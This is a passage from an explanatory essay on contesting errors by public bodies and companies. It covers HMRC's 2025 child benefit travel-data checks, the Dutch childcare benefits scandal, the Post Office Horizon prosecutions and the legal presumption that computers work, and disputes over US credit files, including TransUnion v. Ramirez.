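Child benefit is a weekly payment to people raising children in the UK, worth £27.05 for a first child in 2026–27. After a family's first claim, HMRC may have no contact with them until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after the family emigrates. HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million in 2024–25 through this and other kinds of error and fraud.

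In 2024 HMRC tested a way to find claimants who had left the UK, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants against airline records and identified those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

These records are a poor guide to where someone lives. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a journey. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry would appear not to have returned. HMRC knew this. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked whether the person was still employed in Britain, using Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show wages and the tax taken from them. This check removed about one match in eight before HMRC stopped anyone's payments.

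When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved the PAYE check to the end of the process. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. HMRC also replaced the form for people who had travelled within the European Economic Area. In the new 14-page form, it asked 73 questions and requested documents such as passports, payslips and letters from a school and a doctor. HMRC had not tested this form, and believes that most of the people it contacted received it.

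The search for absences also went back five years instead of 12 months, so some parents came under suspicion for absences before their child was born. Nobody had planned the longer search period, and HMRC noticed it only after the expansion had begun.

HMRC stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then wrote to the claimant and allowed a month for proof of residence. If no reply came, it ended the claim. An internal report quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* gave "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility" as one reason for stopping the money first.

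The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Their airline booking made it look as though they had emigrated. People in Northern Ireland often came home through Dublin Airport and across the land border, where no British record showed their return. HMRC eventually confirmed that 744 (90%) of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants it had contacted were eligible. The pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which officials thought might be why they had missed the problem.

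By mid-October 2025, HMRC had learned from claimants' calls that something was wrong. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month, introduced a simpler PAYE check for those already open, and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It also apologised and gave people four more weeks to reply. By mid-November the PAYE check had automatically restored payments to 5,327 claimants. In a briefing for advisers, reproduced in Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks*, HMRC still said it was confident that most of the suspensions were correct. It eventually confirmed that about 61% of the people affected were eligible.

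### From 8% ineligible to 41%

In September 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, sent Parliament's Treasury Committee a letter with a table of how the cases had ended. The figures below come from that letter (Marks, 2026).

| Date | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
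| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

The share rose from 8% to 41% because HMRC cleared eligible claimants faster than it ruled others ineligible, not because more claimants had left the country. It could clear an eligible person as soon as they telephoned or it found a British wage record, so most of the cases closed by December had ended in the claimant's favour. Between December and February it closed about 9,500 more and found roughly 8,600 of those people ineligible.

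HMRC probably made many of its later findings of ineligibility because the claimant had not replied. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Marks told MPs in January that 5,600 enquiries were still open because the person had not responded to letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed these people to have left the country. If HMRC later found all of them ineligible, they would make up about 60% of the July figure of 9,300.

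That estimate is rough, because HMRC later corrected its figures. In January it reported resuming payments to 17,048 people by the end of December, but the corrected table shows only 12,800 people confirmed eligible by then and 10,000 cases still open. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises an earlier letter in which Marks attributed the revision to data-recording errors.

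HMRC has not published how many of the 9,300 findings were based on a claimant's failure to reply. When an MP asked in February what had become of the open enquiries, the minister's answer gave no figures because HMRC was still checking them (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*). In another answer, Tomlinson told Parliament that HMRC cannot fully separate the people it cleared through PAYE records from those who supplied their own evidence. Without that breakdown, nobody can work out how many eligible people would have lost their benefit if they had been left to prove their own case.

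### What silence can show

How much an agency can infer from a missing reply depends on who would have replied. Suppose it writes to 100 people, of whom 40 are ineligible and 60 are eligible, roughly the proportions HMRC found. If 57 of the eligible people reply and none of the ineligible people do, 43 people stay silent, 40 of whom are ineligible. If the agency treated silence as ineligibility, it would be right in 93% of those cases.

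If only 24 of the eligible people reply, perhaps because the form is long or the letter gets lost, 76 people stay silent. Of these, the same 40 are ineligible, so the agency would be right about only 53% of them. If eligible and ineligible people are equally likely to reply, silence is no evidence of whether someone is eligible, and the chance that a silent person is ineligible stays at 40%.

Michigan was probably close to this last case. Someone who no longer used the benefits website would miss the questionnaire whether or not they had cheated. Marks's assumption about the people who did not respond was more reasonable than Michigan's, because a British parent who depended on child benefit would notice when it stopped, while someone who had emigrated and knew they were no longer entitled had little reason to call.

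But some eligible people may not have replied. A parent who was ill or struggled with English might not have managed a 73-question form, and a better-off one might have decided that £27 a week was not worth the effort. Some people who move to the European Union also remain eligible under Britain's withdrawal agreement, so even a correct guess that they had left would not show that they had lost their entitlement.

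Late challenges give a little evidence of such mistakes. By April 2026, HMRC had reopened 507 cases it had decided against the claimant, after people asked it to reconsider. The number found ineligible fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July. In the 2024 pilot, HMRC at first counted 933 eligible people among 3,656 enquiries, according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. The National Audit Office later counted 1,411. Late evidence or corrections to the records may explain part of that increase.

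HMRC may also have let some ineligible people keep their payments once it accepted a telephone call as proof. It thinks this is why it found a smaller share of people ineligible than in the pilot. Such mistakes cost public money, but they do not leave an eligible family without income while it looks for documents.

### Decisions taken by staff

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end claims. Staff handled each case manually, using guidance, and judged the evidence claimants sent. Their involvement matters legally because special rights to contest a decision, such as those in European Union law, often apply only when no person was meaningfully involved.

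The statement may be accurate, but it leaves open how much the staff could decide. A person can correct a computer's output only with information the computer did not use, or with time to find it. At the busiest point the staff opened about 5,200 enquiries a week, and HMRC had judged its temporary staff too inexperienced to interpret employment records. When they suspended a payment, they had a travel match and the results of a few basic checks, such as whether the claimant had died or was a government employee posted abroad. None of this would have revealed a cancelled flight. Michigan's cases with staff involvement had a similar weakness.

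### Why Michigan took years and HMRC took weeks

Michigan made automated fraud findings for 22 months before it stopped. It took until 2017 to finish reviewing them and until 2024 to settle the claim for damages. HMRC stopped opening enquiries about two weeks after it noticed the problem. Part of the difference is that changing a process is quicker than correcting every case, but HMRC did both faster. By the end of December, it had completed 93% of the enquiries in which it eventually confirmed the claimant was eligible.

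The most important difference was probably that HMRC stopped a payment people were expecting, so they noticed within weeks and complained at the same time. Weekly calls about the scheme rose from 132 in mid-September to about 2,800 in late October, and HMRC answered them. Michigan mostly pursued people over past benefits, and some learned of the accusation only when money disappeared from a tax refund. Its telephone lines were so overloaded that the agency heard little from those who did find out.

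Formal complaints did not increase, so HMRC would have missed the problem if it had relied on them. It paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation and presented this low figure to auditors as a sign of how claimants had fared. But people had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, so the figure mainly reflects who asked and could prove either one.

HMRC could also correct many errors without help from claimants because, as the tax authority, it already held wage records showing that thousands of people were still working in Britain. Michigan had only quarterly wage totals for many of the people it accused. It had to ask employers for the weekly details, and it had dismissed many of the staff who could have asked.

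Outside pressure came sooner in Britain as well. Newspapers and the Treasury Committee took up the complaints in October 2025, while HMRC was still opening enquiries, and Marks had to explain the scheme to MPs the following month. In Michigan, lawyers received many calls soon after MiDAS began making accusations in October 2013, but each client had a separate case, and it took time to see that they shared a cause. Michigan also had more to lose by admitting the error, since it had imposed heavy fines and faced lawsuits over them, while HMRC mostly had to resume payments and make up the missed ones.

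HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a shorter form and moved the PAYE check back to the start of the process. Claimants now have a month to reply before payments stop and another month before HMRC decides whether to end the claim. By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of the people in the closed cases ineligible. That share could change a great deal as the remaining cases close, as it did the first time.

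Someone who answers neither letter still loses the benefit. HMRC has reopened cases when claimants asked it to, but it has not published a review of people who never replied, so the error rate among them is unknown. Michigan learned how many of its unappealed findings it could not support only because it reviewed them without waiting for claimants to ask.

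## Dutch childcare benefits and the Post Office, where courts believed the authority

An easier way to appeal would have helped many people in Michigan who never replied, but it would have helped parents in the Netherlands and subpostmasters in Britain less, because many of them contested the accusations and lost. The Dutch tax authority demanded years of childcare benefit back from parents, often over small gaps in their paperwork. The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its branches, because its accounting software, Horizon, reported that money was missing. In both countries, judges relied on information from the organisation making the accusation.

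### How Dutch parents came under suspicion

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The benefits agency, formerly part of the tax authority, pays it in advance. After the year ends, it can ask parents to prove what the childcare cost and that they paid their own share.

From 2013 the agency used a statistical model to help choose whom to check. The model gave each application a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff were not told why a score was high. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators from March 2016 to October 2018 had been whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The regulator ruled this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality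 data.

Officials could also treat all of a childminding agency's clients as suspects if they suspected the agency of fraud. In 2014 they stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used one agency in Eindhoven before examining whether each parent was entitled to them.

The model influenced which parents were checked, but it did not decide whether they had broken a rule or calculate what they owed. Removing the nationality indicator would have made the selection fairer, but the selected parents would have faced the same demands. Officials also recorded some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could prevent them from getting a personal repayment plan and so make the debt harder to manage.

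### How a missing €500 became a debt of €9,000

The debts were so large because the agency read the law to mean that parents who could prove only part of the required payments had to repay the whole year's benefit. The government gazette, Staatscourant (2019), published an example of the proportional rule that replaced this one. A childcare provider charges €10,000 for the year. The parent receives €9,000 in benefit and should contribute €1,000, but pays the provider only €9,500 in total.

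| | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that count | €0 | €9,500 |
| Benefit due at 90% | €0 | €8,550 |
| Parent must repay | €9,000 | €450 |

Under the old rule, the parent had to repay 18 times the missing €500, although almost all the benefit had gone to the childcare provider. A parent who had used childcare for several years could face a similar demand for each year.

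The Childcare Act did not require this. The highest administrative court for these cases is a division of the Raad van State, or Council of State. Its review of its own conduct, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), acknowledges that the Act did not specify what should happen to parents who failed to meet their obligations. The court had to choose an interpretation, and from 2011, two years before the agency introduced its risk model, it accepted the agency's.

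Some officials had doubts long before the court did. In 2013, agency staff concluded that reclaiming a full year's benefit over the smallest shortfall was disproportionate, but their plan to change the practice failed.

### Why the parents lost in court

Judges dismissed many appeals for procedural reasons, without considering the debt. Parents had to challenge each year's decision separately, and courts treated any unchallenged decision as lawful. Parents also had to pay a court fee and submit their grounds for appeal on time. Many could not manage this, particularly without a lawyer. The state subsidised legal help for court appeals but not for the objection that parents had to make to the agency first.

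Judges who considered a case relied heavily on the agency's file. The agency had to hand over every relevant document, but later investigations found that it had withheld some. According to the Raad van State, this did not come to light in the appeals it heard. Parents did complain that papers they had sent in were missing, and the court sometimes let them submit the evidence again. The agency's use of nationality in risk profiles did not come to light either, because no parent raised it on appeal, and they could hardly have done so without knowing how the agency had selected them.

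The judges also often did not know that the agency was taking money families needed to live on. They ruled on whether a debt was lawful, while disputes about collecting it went to the civil courts.

Better evidence would not have helped every parent. In a case like the €500 example, the parent would lose even if both sides agreed on the facts, because the court accepted the all-or-nothing rule. In July 2018 it rejected a mother's argument that a demand for repayment violated her right to family life, in a ruling that Barkhuysen and van Emmerik (2019) discuss.

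As with Robodebt, the agency could lose a case without changing how it treated everyone else. In March 2017 the court ruled that the agency had wrongly stopped payments to one of the Eindhoven parents. Sandra Palmen, a senior legal specialist at the agency, wrote a memo criticising its conduct and recommending compensation for the group. Managers did not act on her advice.

The court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule on 23 October 2019. In its judgment, reproduced with a commentary by Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), the court explained that the many cases over the years had shown how serious the financial consequences were. The volume of appeals did eventually influence the court, but this took eight years, and the court did not automatically reopen cases that parents had already lost.

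A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the judges had neglected their duty to protect individuals. Brenninkmeijer (2021), a former national ombudsman, wrote that the court had given the tax authority free rein. The court's president, van Ettekoven (2021), replied that it was highly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge a court's legal reasoning. The court had regarded the strict rule as mandatory, and applying one rule to everyone has some value. But the court changed the rule in 2019 even though the Act had not changed, so it probably could have done so earlier.

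The Raad van State eventually agreed it had kept to the rule for too long, and apologised. It still thinks full repayment was appropriate when a parent could prove nothing. It also concluded that judges should be more critical of the information an agency supplies and investigate the facts themselves when one side is much weaker.

### Compensation in 2026

The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It had expected to compensate a few thousand parents, but about 69,500 came forward. It recognised about 44,000 of them as victims, and each receives at least €30,000. According to a ministerial answer published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, the average amount after a full assessment was about €40,400, and the total paid by the end of 2025 was more than €1.7 billion.

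Parents who lost more than this can apply for their actual damage, and about 16,000 are still waiting for a decision, according to the Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). When the agency misses its deadline, the court gives it another two weeks, although it knows this is unrealistic. Until June 2027 the agency pays no penalty for missing the new deadline, because the court thinks a penalty would not make the agency decide faster.

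Palmen, whose memo went unheeded in 2017, is now the minister responsible for compensation. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion. Palmen wants to finish by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that she is unlikely to meet that date. The bill may also grow, because a November judgment held the state liable for harm to one victim's children. The MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the judgment in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

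After the courts believed the agency without checking, the compensation scheme may have done the same with parents. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 parents were not victims. The government had recognised these parents as victims because the agency supposedly stopped their benefit without sending a letter first. Records of such letters existed, and government auditors later found no reason to doubt them, but ministers would not let the staff assessing claims use them. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file.

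In a case decided in November 2026, the court checked the agency's claim more carefully. A mother wanted compensation for having been labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, and the agency replied that it had found no sign of the label in its systems. The court had agency staff demonstrate at a hearing how they searched. According to the Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026), the agency can no longer simply state that it found nothing. If the file has no relevant documents, the agency must explain which systems it searched and how, so that the parent and the judge can test the answer.

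### How Horizon turned a discrepancy into a theft

Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Most branches were run by subpostmasters, self-employed people who often had a shop in the same building.

Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall. Suppose a branch received £8,000 in cash and a fault made Horizon record the delivery twice. Horizon's figure would be £16,000, so it would report a shortfall of £8,000 although no money was missing. The figures would be the same if the branch had really received £16,000 and someone had stolen half of it. A shortfall alone could not show whether the cause was theft, a mistake at the counter or a software fault.

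The Post Office insisted that subpostmasters make up shortfalls from their own money. They had to accept Horizon's figures at the end of each accounting period to keep trading, and some who could not pay signed accounts they knew did not match their cash. This exposed them to a charge of false accounting as well as theft. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and watched it double as she followed the instructions. In March 2006 auditors found a shortfall of about £36,000 at her branch. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after prosecutors agreed to drop a theft charge that could have sent her to prison.

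Helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems with Horizon. This was false, and it made them less likely to blame the software and kept them from finding each other. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see how many branches were reporting the same problems, and the Post Office denied for years that the software was at fault.

Biles (2025), in *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence*, attributes more than 700 prosecutions to Horizon's failures, while Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* counts over 900. The figures probably differ because the Post Office brought about 700 of the cases itself and other bodies, such as the Crown Prosecution Service, brought the rest. Hundreds of the prosecutions ended in wrongful convictions. In its own cases, the Post Office was the investigator, the prosecutor and the supposed victim.

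### The presumption that computers work

English law made these cases easier to bring. Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer record as evidence in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. It considered the requirement impractical and thought most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by wrong data entry.

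Since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly, though a defendant can rebut this presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked. Even this modest demand was hard for subpostmasters to meet, because they could see only their own branch's transactions, while Fujitsu held the error logs and detailed data that might reveal a fault.

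At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the defence had a computer expert who repeatedly asked for more data. Without those records, he could suggest how Horizon might have caused the shortfall at her Surrey branch, but he could not show that it had. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

The same difficulty arose in civil cases. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, refused to pay a shortfall of about £26,000, and the Post Office sued him. He could not afford a lawyer for the trial. In 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong, and found that the losses were real. The court ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt. Under the expected-value formula, with *B* at 26,000 and *L* at 321,000, a defence was justified only if his chance of winning was above 92%, even if his own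 costs were zero.

### What 555 claimants could see

Alan Bates lost his branch in Wales after questioning Horizon's figures, and spent years bringing other subpostmasters together. Eventually 555 of them sued the Post Office as a group, with money from a company that finances lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds.

Unlike Castleton, the group could spread the cost of lawyers and a computer expert over hundreds of claims and compare what had happened in different branches. A single unexplained shortfall might well be a theft, but a common cause became more likely when hundreds of people who had never met described similar shortfalls. Still, the number of complaints did not prove that the software was faulty, since the Post Office could say that it had caught many thieves.

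Proof came mainly from Fujitsu's internal records, including the Known Error Log, in which its engineers described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office resisted handing over the log, but the claimants' expert eventually obtained it and could compare its entries with events in the branches. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

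Castleton and Bates both got a court hearing, but in Bates the judge, Fraser, could check the Post Office's account against records it had not chosen to present. An appeal corrects factual errors only if the reviewer has evidence that the organisation under challenge did not select and that would look different if the decision were wrong. A second judge who reads the same shortfall report will usually reach the same conclusion, however many people appeal. The Dutch cases show that the reviewer must also be willing to question the organisation's reading of the law.

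The evidence from the case helped the claimants more than the settlement money did. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants only about £12 million, or a little over £20,000 each. In 2021 the Court of Appeal relied on Fraser's findings when it quashed 39 convictions, including those of Hamilton and Misra. But individual appeals were slow. By early 2024 only about 100 convictions had been overturned, and in May Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the rest without requiring anyone to appeal.

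That law did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions. The department had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud, with help from the Post Office, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). In July 2026 it was still being criticised for delays in reviewing these cases.

### Whether to keep the presumption

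The latest confirmed official step towards reform is the Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, which closed in April 2025. The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses, but after Keir Starmer's government ended in 2026, the ministry's website still listed the call as closed, with no outcome. The presumption appears to remain in force.

There are good reasons to keep some form of the legal presumption that computers work correctly. Almost every serious criminal case now involves digital material, and courts handle large numbers of driving offences that depend on automatic devices. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone and camera worked, trials would take longer, including for victims of rape and other violence. Defendants could also demand technical proof when they had no real reason to doubt the record.

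The ministry suggests a narrower reform. It would cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud and plagiarism detectors, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The boundary is difficult to draw. The ministry excludes breathalyser readings, for example, even though a breathalyser also calculates its result.

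Most computer records are accurate, but this supports the presumption less than it seems to because, as with AI detectors, a low overall error rate does not show whether a particular record is correct. If theft causes real shortfalls at 20 of 10,000 branches in a year and Horizon creates false ones at another 20, then 99.8% of branches have no false shortfall, but half of the 40 shortfalls are false.

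In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a compromise to the ministry. Anyone relying on computer evidence would first have to disclose the system's known errors and show how they were managed. They would have to prove that the evidence was reliable only if this disclosure raised doubts. The proposal would add little work for routine records, but under it a subpostmaster would have received the Known Error Log before trial.

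Critics of the current rule agree that it should change but emphasise different problems. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and argues that the Law Commission's original reasoning was wrong. Probable Futures, an academic research project, told the ministry that both the old requirement and the presumption are outdated, because police and prosecutors increasingly use systems whose outputs are probabilities. Such a system can work as designed and still be wrong about a particular person, so proof that it was working correctly would not settle the case. A defendant who receives thousands of error reports would also need someone who can read them, and the project warned that reform would need funding for the people it affects.

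## Credit files and credit scores

American consumers have better access to their credit files than Seema Misra had to Fujitsu's records. Federal law lets them see the file and requires the company that keeps it to investigate any entry they dispute.

A credit file records what a person has borrowed and how they have repaid it. Three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile files on most American adults from information that lenders send them, and sell reports to banks, landlords and car dealers. A credit score is a number that software calculates from the file to estimate how likely the person is to repay. Consumers cannot opt out of this system. A person can look for a document that contradicts a wrong entry in their file, but has no similar evidence for disputing a doubtful score calculated from an accurate file.

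### From a letter to a code

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 sets the rules for disputes. A typical one goes as follows:

1. The consumer tells the credit bureau which entry is wrong, and can enclose evidence.
2. The bureau reduces the complaint to a short code, such as one meaning "this account is not mine". It sends the code electronically to the *furnisher*, the company that supplied the entry.
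3. The furnisher compares the query with its own records and replies that the entry is correct, needs changing or should be deleted.
4. The bureau usually does what the furnisher says and tells the consumer the result, normally within 30 days.

Unlike in Michigan, the default rule favours the consumer, because the bureau must remove an entry if nobody can verify it. But the company that supplied the entry can "verify" it by checking that the bureau's copy matches its own. If that company recorded the debt against the wrong person, the two copies will match and the error will stay on the file.

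ProPublica (2026) reported that Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had good evidence of an error in her credit file, but her disputes failed to correct it. The file showed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, which cut her score by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the three credit bureaus and then complained through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt was hers, without addressing her documents. In December 2025 she sent a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she was not responsible. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it did not believe the request had come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

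The bureaus have few people to read such letters. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million entries. If they had examined every entry themselves, working 2,000 hours a year each, they would have had about 32 seconds for each. TransUnion told ProPublica that it had since added staff, but would not say how many.

### How often the files are wrong

In December 2012, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, published what is still the best-known measurement of errors in credit reports. The agency had researchers help 1,001 consumers go through their reports and dispute any mistakes.

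| Result | Consumers | Share of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Found an error that might affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Saw a score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a lower-risk band, where loans may be cheaper | 52 | 5% |

About four in five of the people who found an error got a correction, which suggests that the system works fairly well for someone with free expert help. The study could not show whether the others were mistaken or the furnishers wrongly confirmed their own records, because the ordinary dispute process decided who was right.

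In a follow-up published in 2015, the Commission returned to 121 people whose disputes had not fully succeeded. By then 37 accepted that the entry was correct, but 84 still believed that at least part of it was wrong. Of those 84, 38 planned to continue their disputes and 42 planned to give up, though some of those giving up may have been mistaken about the entry.

### What happened when the regulator withdrew

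People who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards the complaint, requires an answer and publishes how the company closed the case. In 2022 the CFPB criticised the credit bureaus' "shoddy investigation practices", and over the next few years the credit bureaus resolved more complaints in consumers' favour. In February 2025 the Trump administration appointed an acting director who halted nearly all of the CFPB's work and tried to dismiss most of its staff.

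ProPublica's analysis of the complaint data shows a steep fall in how often two of the three companies granted relief, such as changing an entry. Experian's rate fell from nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 to less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's began to drop in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's showed no similar decline.

The companies blame complaints from credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative entries. They say these firms submit huge numbers of complaints, often about accurate information. The volume is large, at 5.1 million credit reporting complaints since March 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gutted Consumer Financial Protection Bureau leaves some without credit help*. TransUnion also says it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to an internal channel, whose results are not public, so part of its decline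 may reflect a change in where it handles them.

Equifax's record makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to bad complaints, since credit repair firms have reason to write to all three companies. Equifax was in a different legal position from the other two. Days before the change of administration, it had agreed to pay $15 million and reform its disputes process under a binding order, with several years of compliance ahead. The order did not specifically cover complaints sent through the CFPB, and Equifax is only one company. Still, the figures fit the view of Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, that the bureaus make an effort only when a regulator or a lawsuit forces them to.

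In the main enforcement case still in progress, the CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025 over how it investigates disputes. The CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* alleges that Experian routinely only sent a dispute to the furnisher and applied the answer, even when it had evidence that the furnisher was unreliable. It also alleges that Experian let deleted entries return when a new company reported the same debt. Experian denies this and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

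The CFPB asked for a pause in the case so that its new leadership could review it, but a judge refused in March 2025, as Law360 reported. In October the judge rejected Experian's latest attempt to have claims dismissed as filed too late, and in January 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a law firm's review, counts six other credit-reporting actions that the agency dropped. ProPublica found that the CFPB had also approved a case against TransUnion in July 2024, over practices similar to those at Equifax, but never brought it.

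Complaining has become harder too. In early 2026, a week after a letter from the industry's lobbying group, the CFPB added three notices that people must click through before complaining. According to the Senate Banking Committee, four senators objected in letters to Experian and TransUnion that the notices warn people about impeding others who "have correctly followed the process". The CFPB says it wants to keep out bots and credit repair firms so it can help legitimate consumers. But a warning adds little work for a firm that files thousands of complaints, and it may discourage someone who is unsure whether they are allowed to object.

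### Six thousand people with no right to sue

If the regulator does not act, a consumer can sue, and the Act makes suing more worthwhile than most disputes. For a wilful violation, a court can award between $100 and $1,000 without proof of financial loss, add punitive damages, and make the company pay the consumer's lawyer. These provisions raise *B* and lower *C* in the expected-value formula. But the consumer must have standing, and in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court held that most of the people in the case did not.

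In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and TransUnion's report carried an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The salesman refused to sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy the car in her own name.

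TransUnion had compared only first and last names, not dates of birth, so the alert was bound to flag thousands of people who only shared a name with someone on the list. When Ramirez asked for his file, the copy TransUnion sent him did not mention the alert. A separate letter did, but it lacked the required summary of his rights.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters over seven months. A jury awarded each of them more than $7,300, or over $60 million in total, and an appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million. Before the trial, both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of these people to potential creditors during that period. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's own files.

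By five votes to four, the Supreme Court ruled that the 6,332 could not claim damages over the alerts in federal court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's reasoning for the majority ran as follows:

1. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm. Congress can give people a right to sue, but it cannot turn something harmless into an injury.
2. A harm that is not physical or financial counts if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised.
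3. The 1,853 had such a harm, because telling a business that a customer may be a terrorist resembles defamation. It did not matter that the alert said only "potential match".
4. Defamation requires that somebody else receive the statement. The Supreme Court compared the other 6,332 alerts to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.
5. A risk that the alert might go out later could justify an order to prevent it, if the danger were serious and close. It could not justify damages for people to whom nothing had yet happened.

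Kavanaugh also thought that allowing unharmed people to sue would give private lawyers the government's job of deciding when to enforce the law. The majority rejected the claims over the confusing letters for everyone except Ramirez. SCOTUSblog reported that no other class member had shown that they had opened the letters.

Justice Clarence Thomas, usually one of the Court's most conservative members, dissented with the three liberals. He argued that when a law creates a duty to a particular person, breaking that duty has historically been enough for the person to sue. He therefore thought the majority had taken from Congress the power to "create and define rights", a phrase quoted in *Access to Justice* by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which had filed a brief on Ramirez's side. Justice Elena Kagan would have kept the requirement of a real harm but deferred far more to Congress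 about what counts as one. She also thought it was not speculative to expect a company that sells credit reports to sell these. The federal government had also argued that the whole class faced a material risk of harm, according to the CFPB's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*.

The majority had a point about compensation. Someone whose report nobody had read, and who may not have known about the alert, had not obviously lost anything worth nearly $5,000. But the comparison with a desk drawer is weak, because people put letters in drawers to keep them private, while TransUnion compiles files to sell them. Within seven months it had sent out the files of almost a quarter of the class.

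The ruling also reduced what the error cost TransUnion, even though the company had used the same poor method for all 8,185 people. At the appeals court's rate of about $4,900 each, paying only the 1,853 would have cost roughly $9 million instead of $40 million. The other 6,332 people could still ask for a correction, and state courts may hear claims that federal courts cannot. But under the ruling, a person who finds a false alert before any lender sees it has a weaker federal claim than one who waits until a lender denies them a loan because of it.

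### A wrong score from a correct file

A consumer can check every entry in a credit file and still miss an error in the score. Between 17 March and 8 April 2022, Equifax miscalculated some people's scores because of a coding mistake. The mistake did not affect the information in their credit reports, so checking the reports would not have revealed it.

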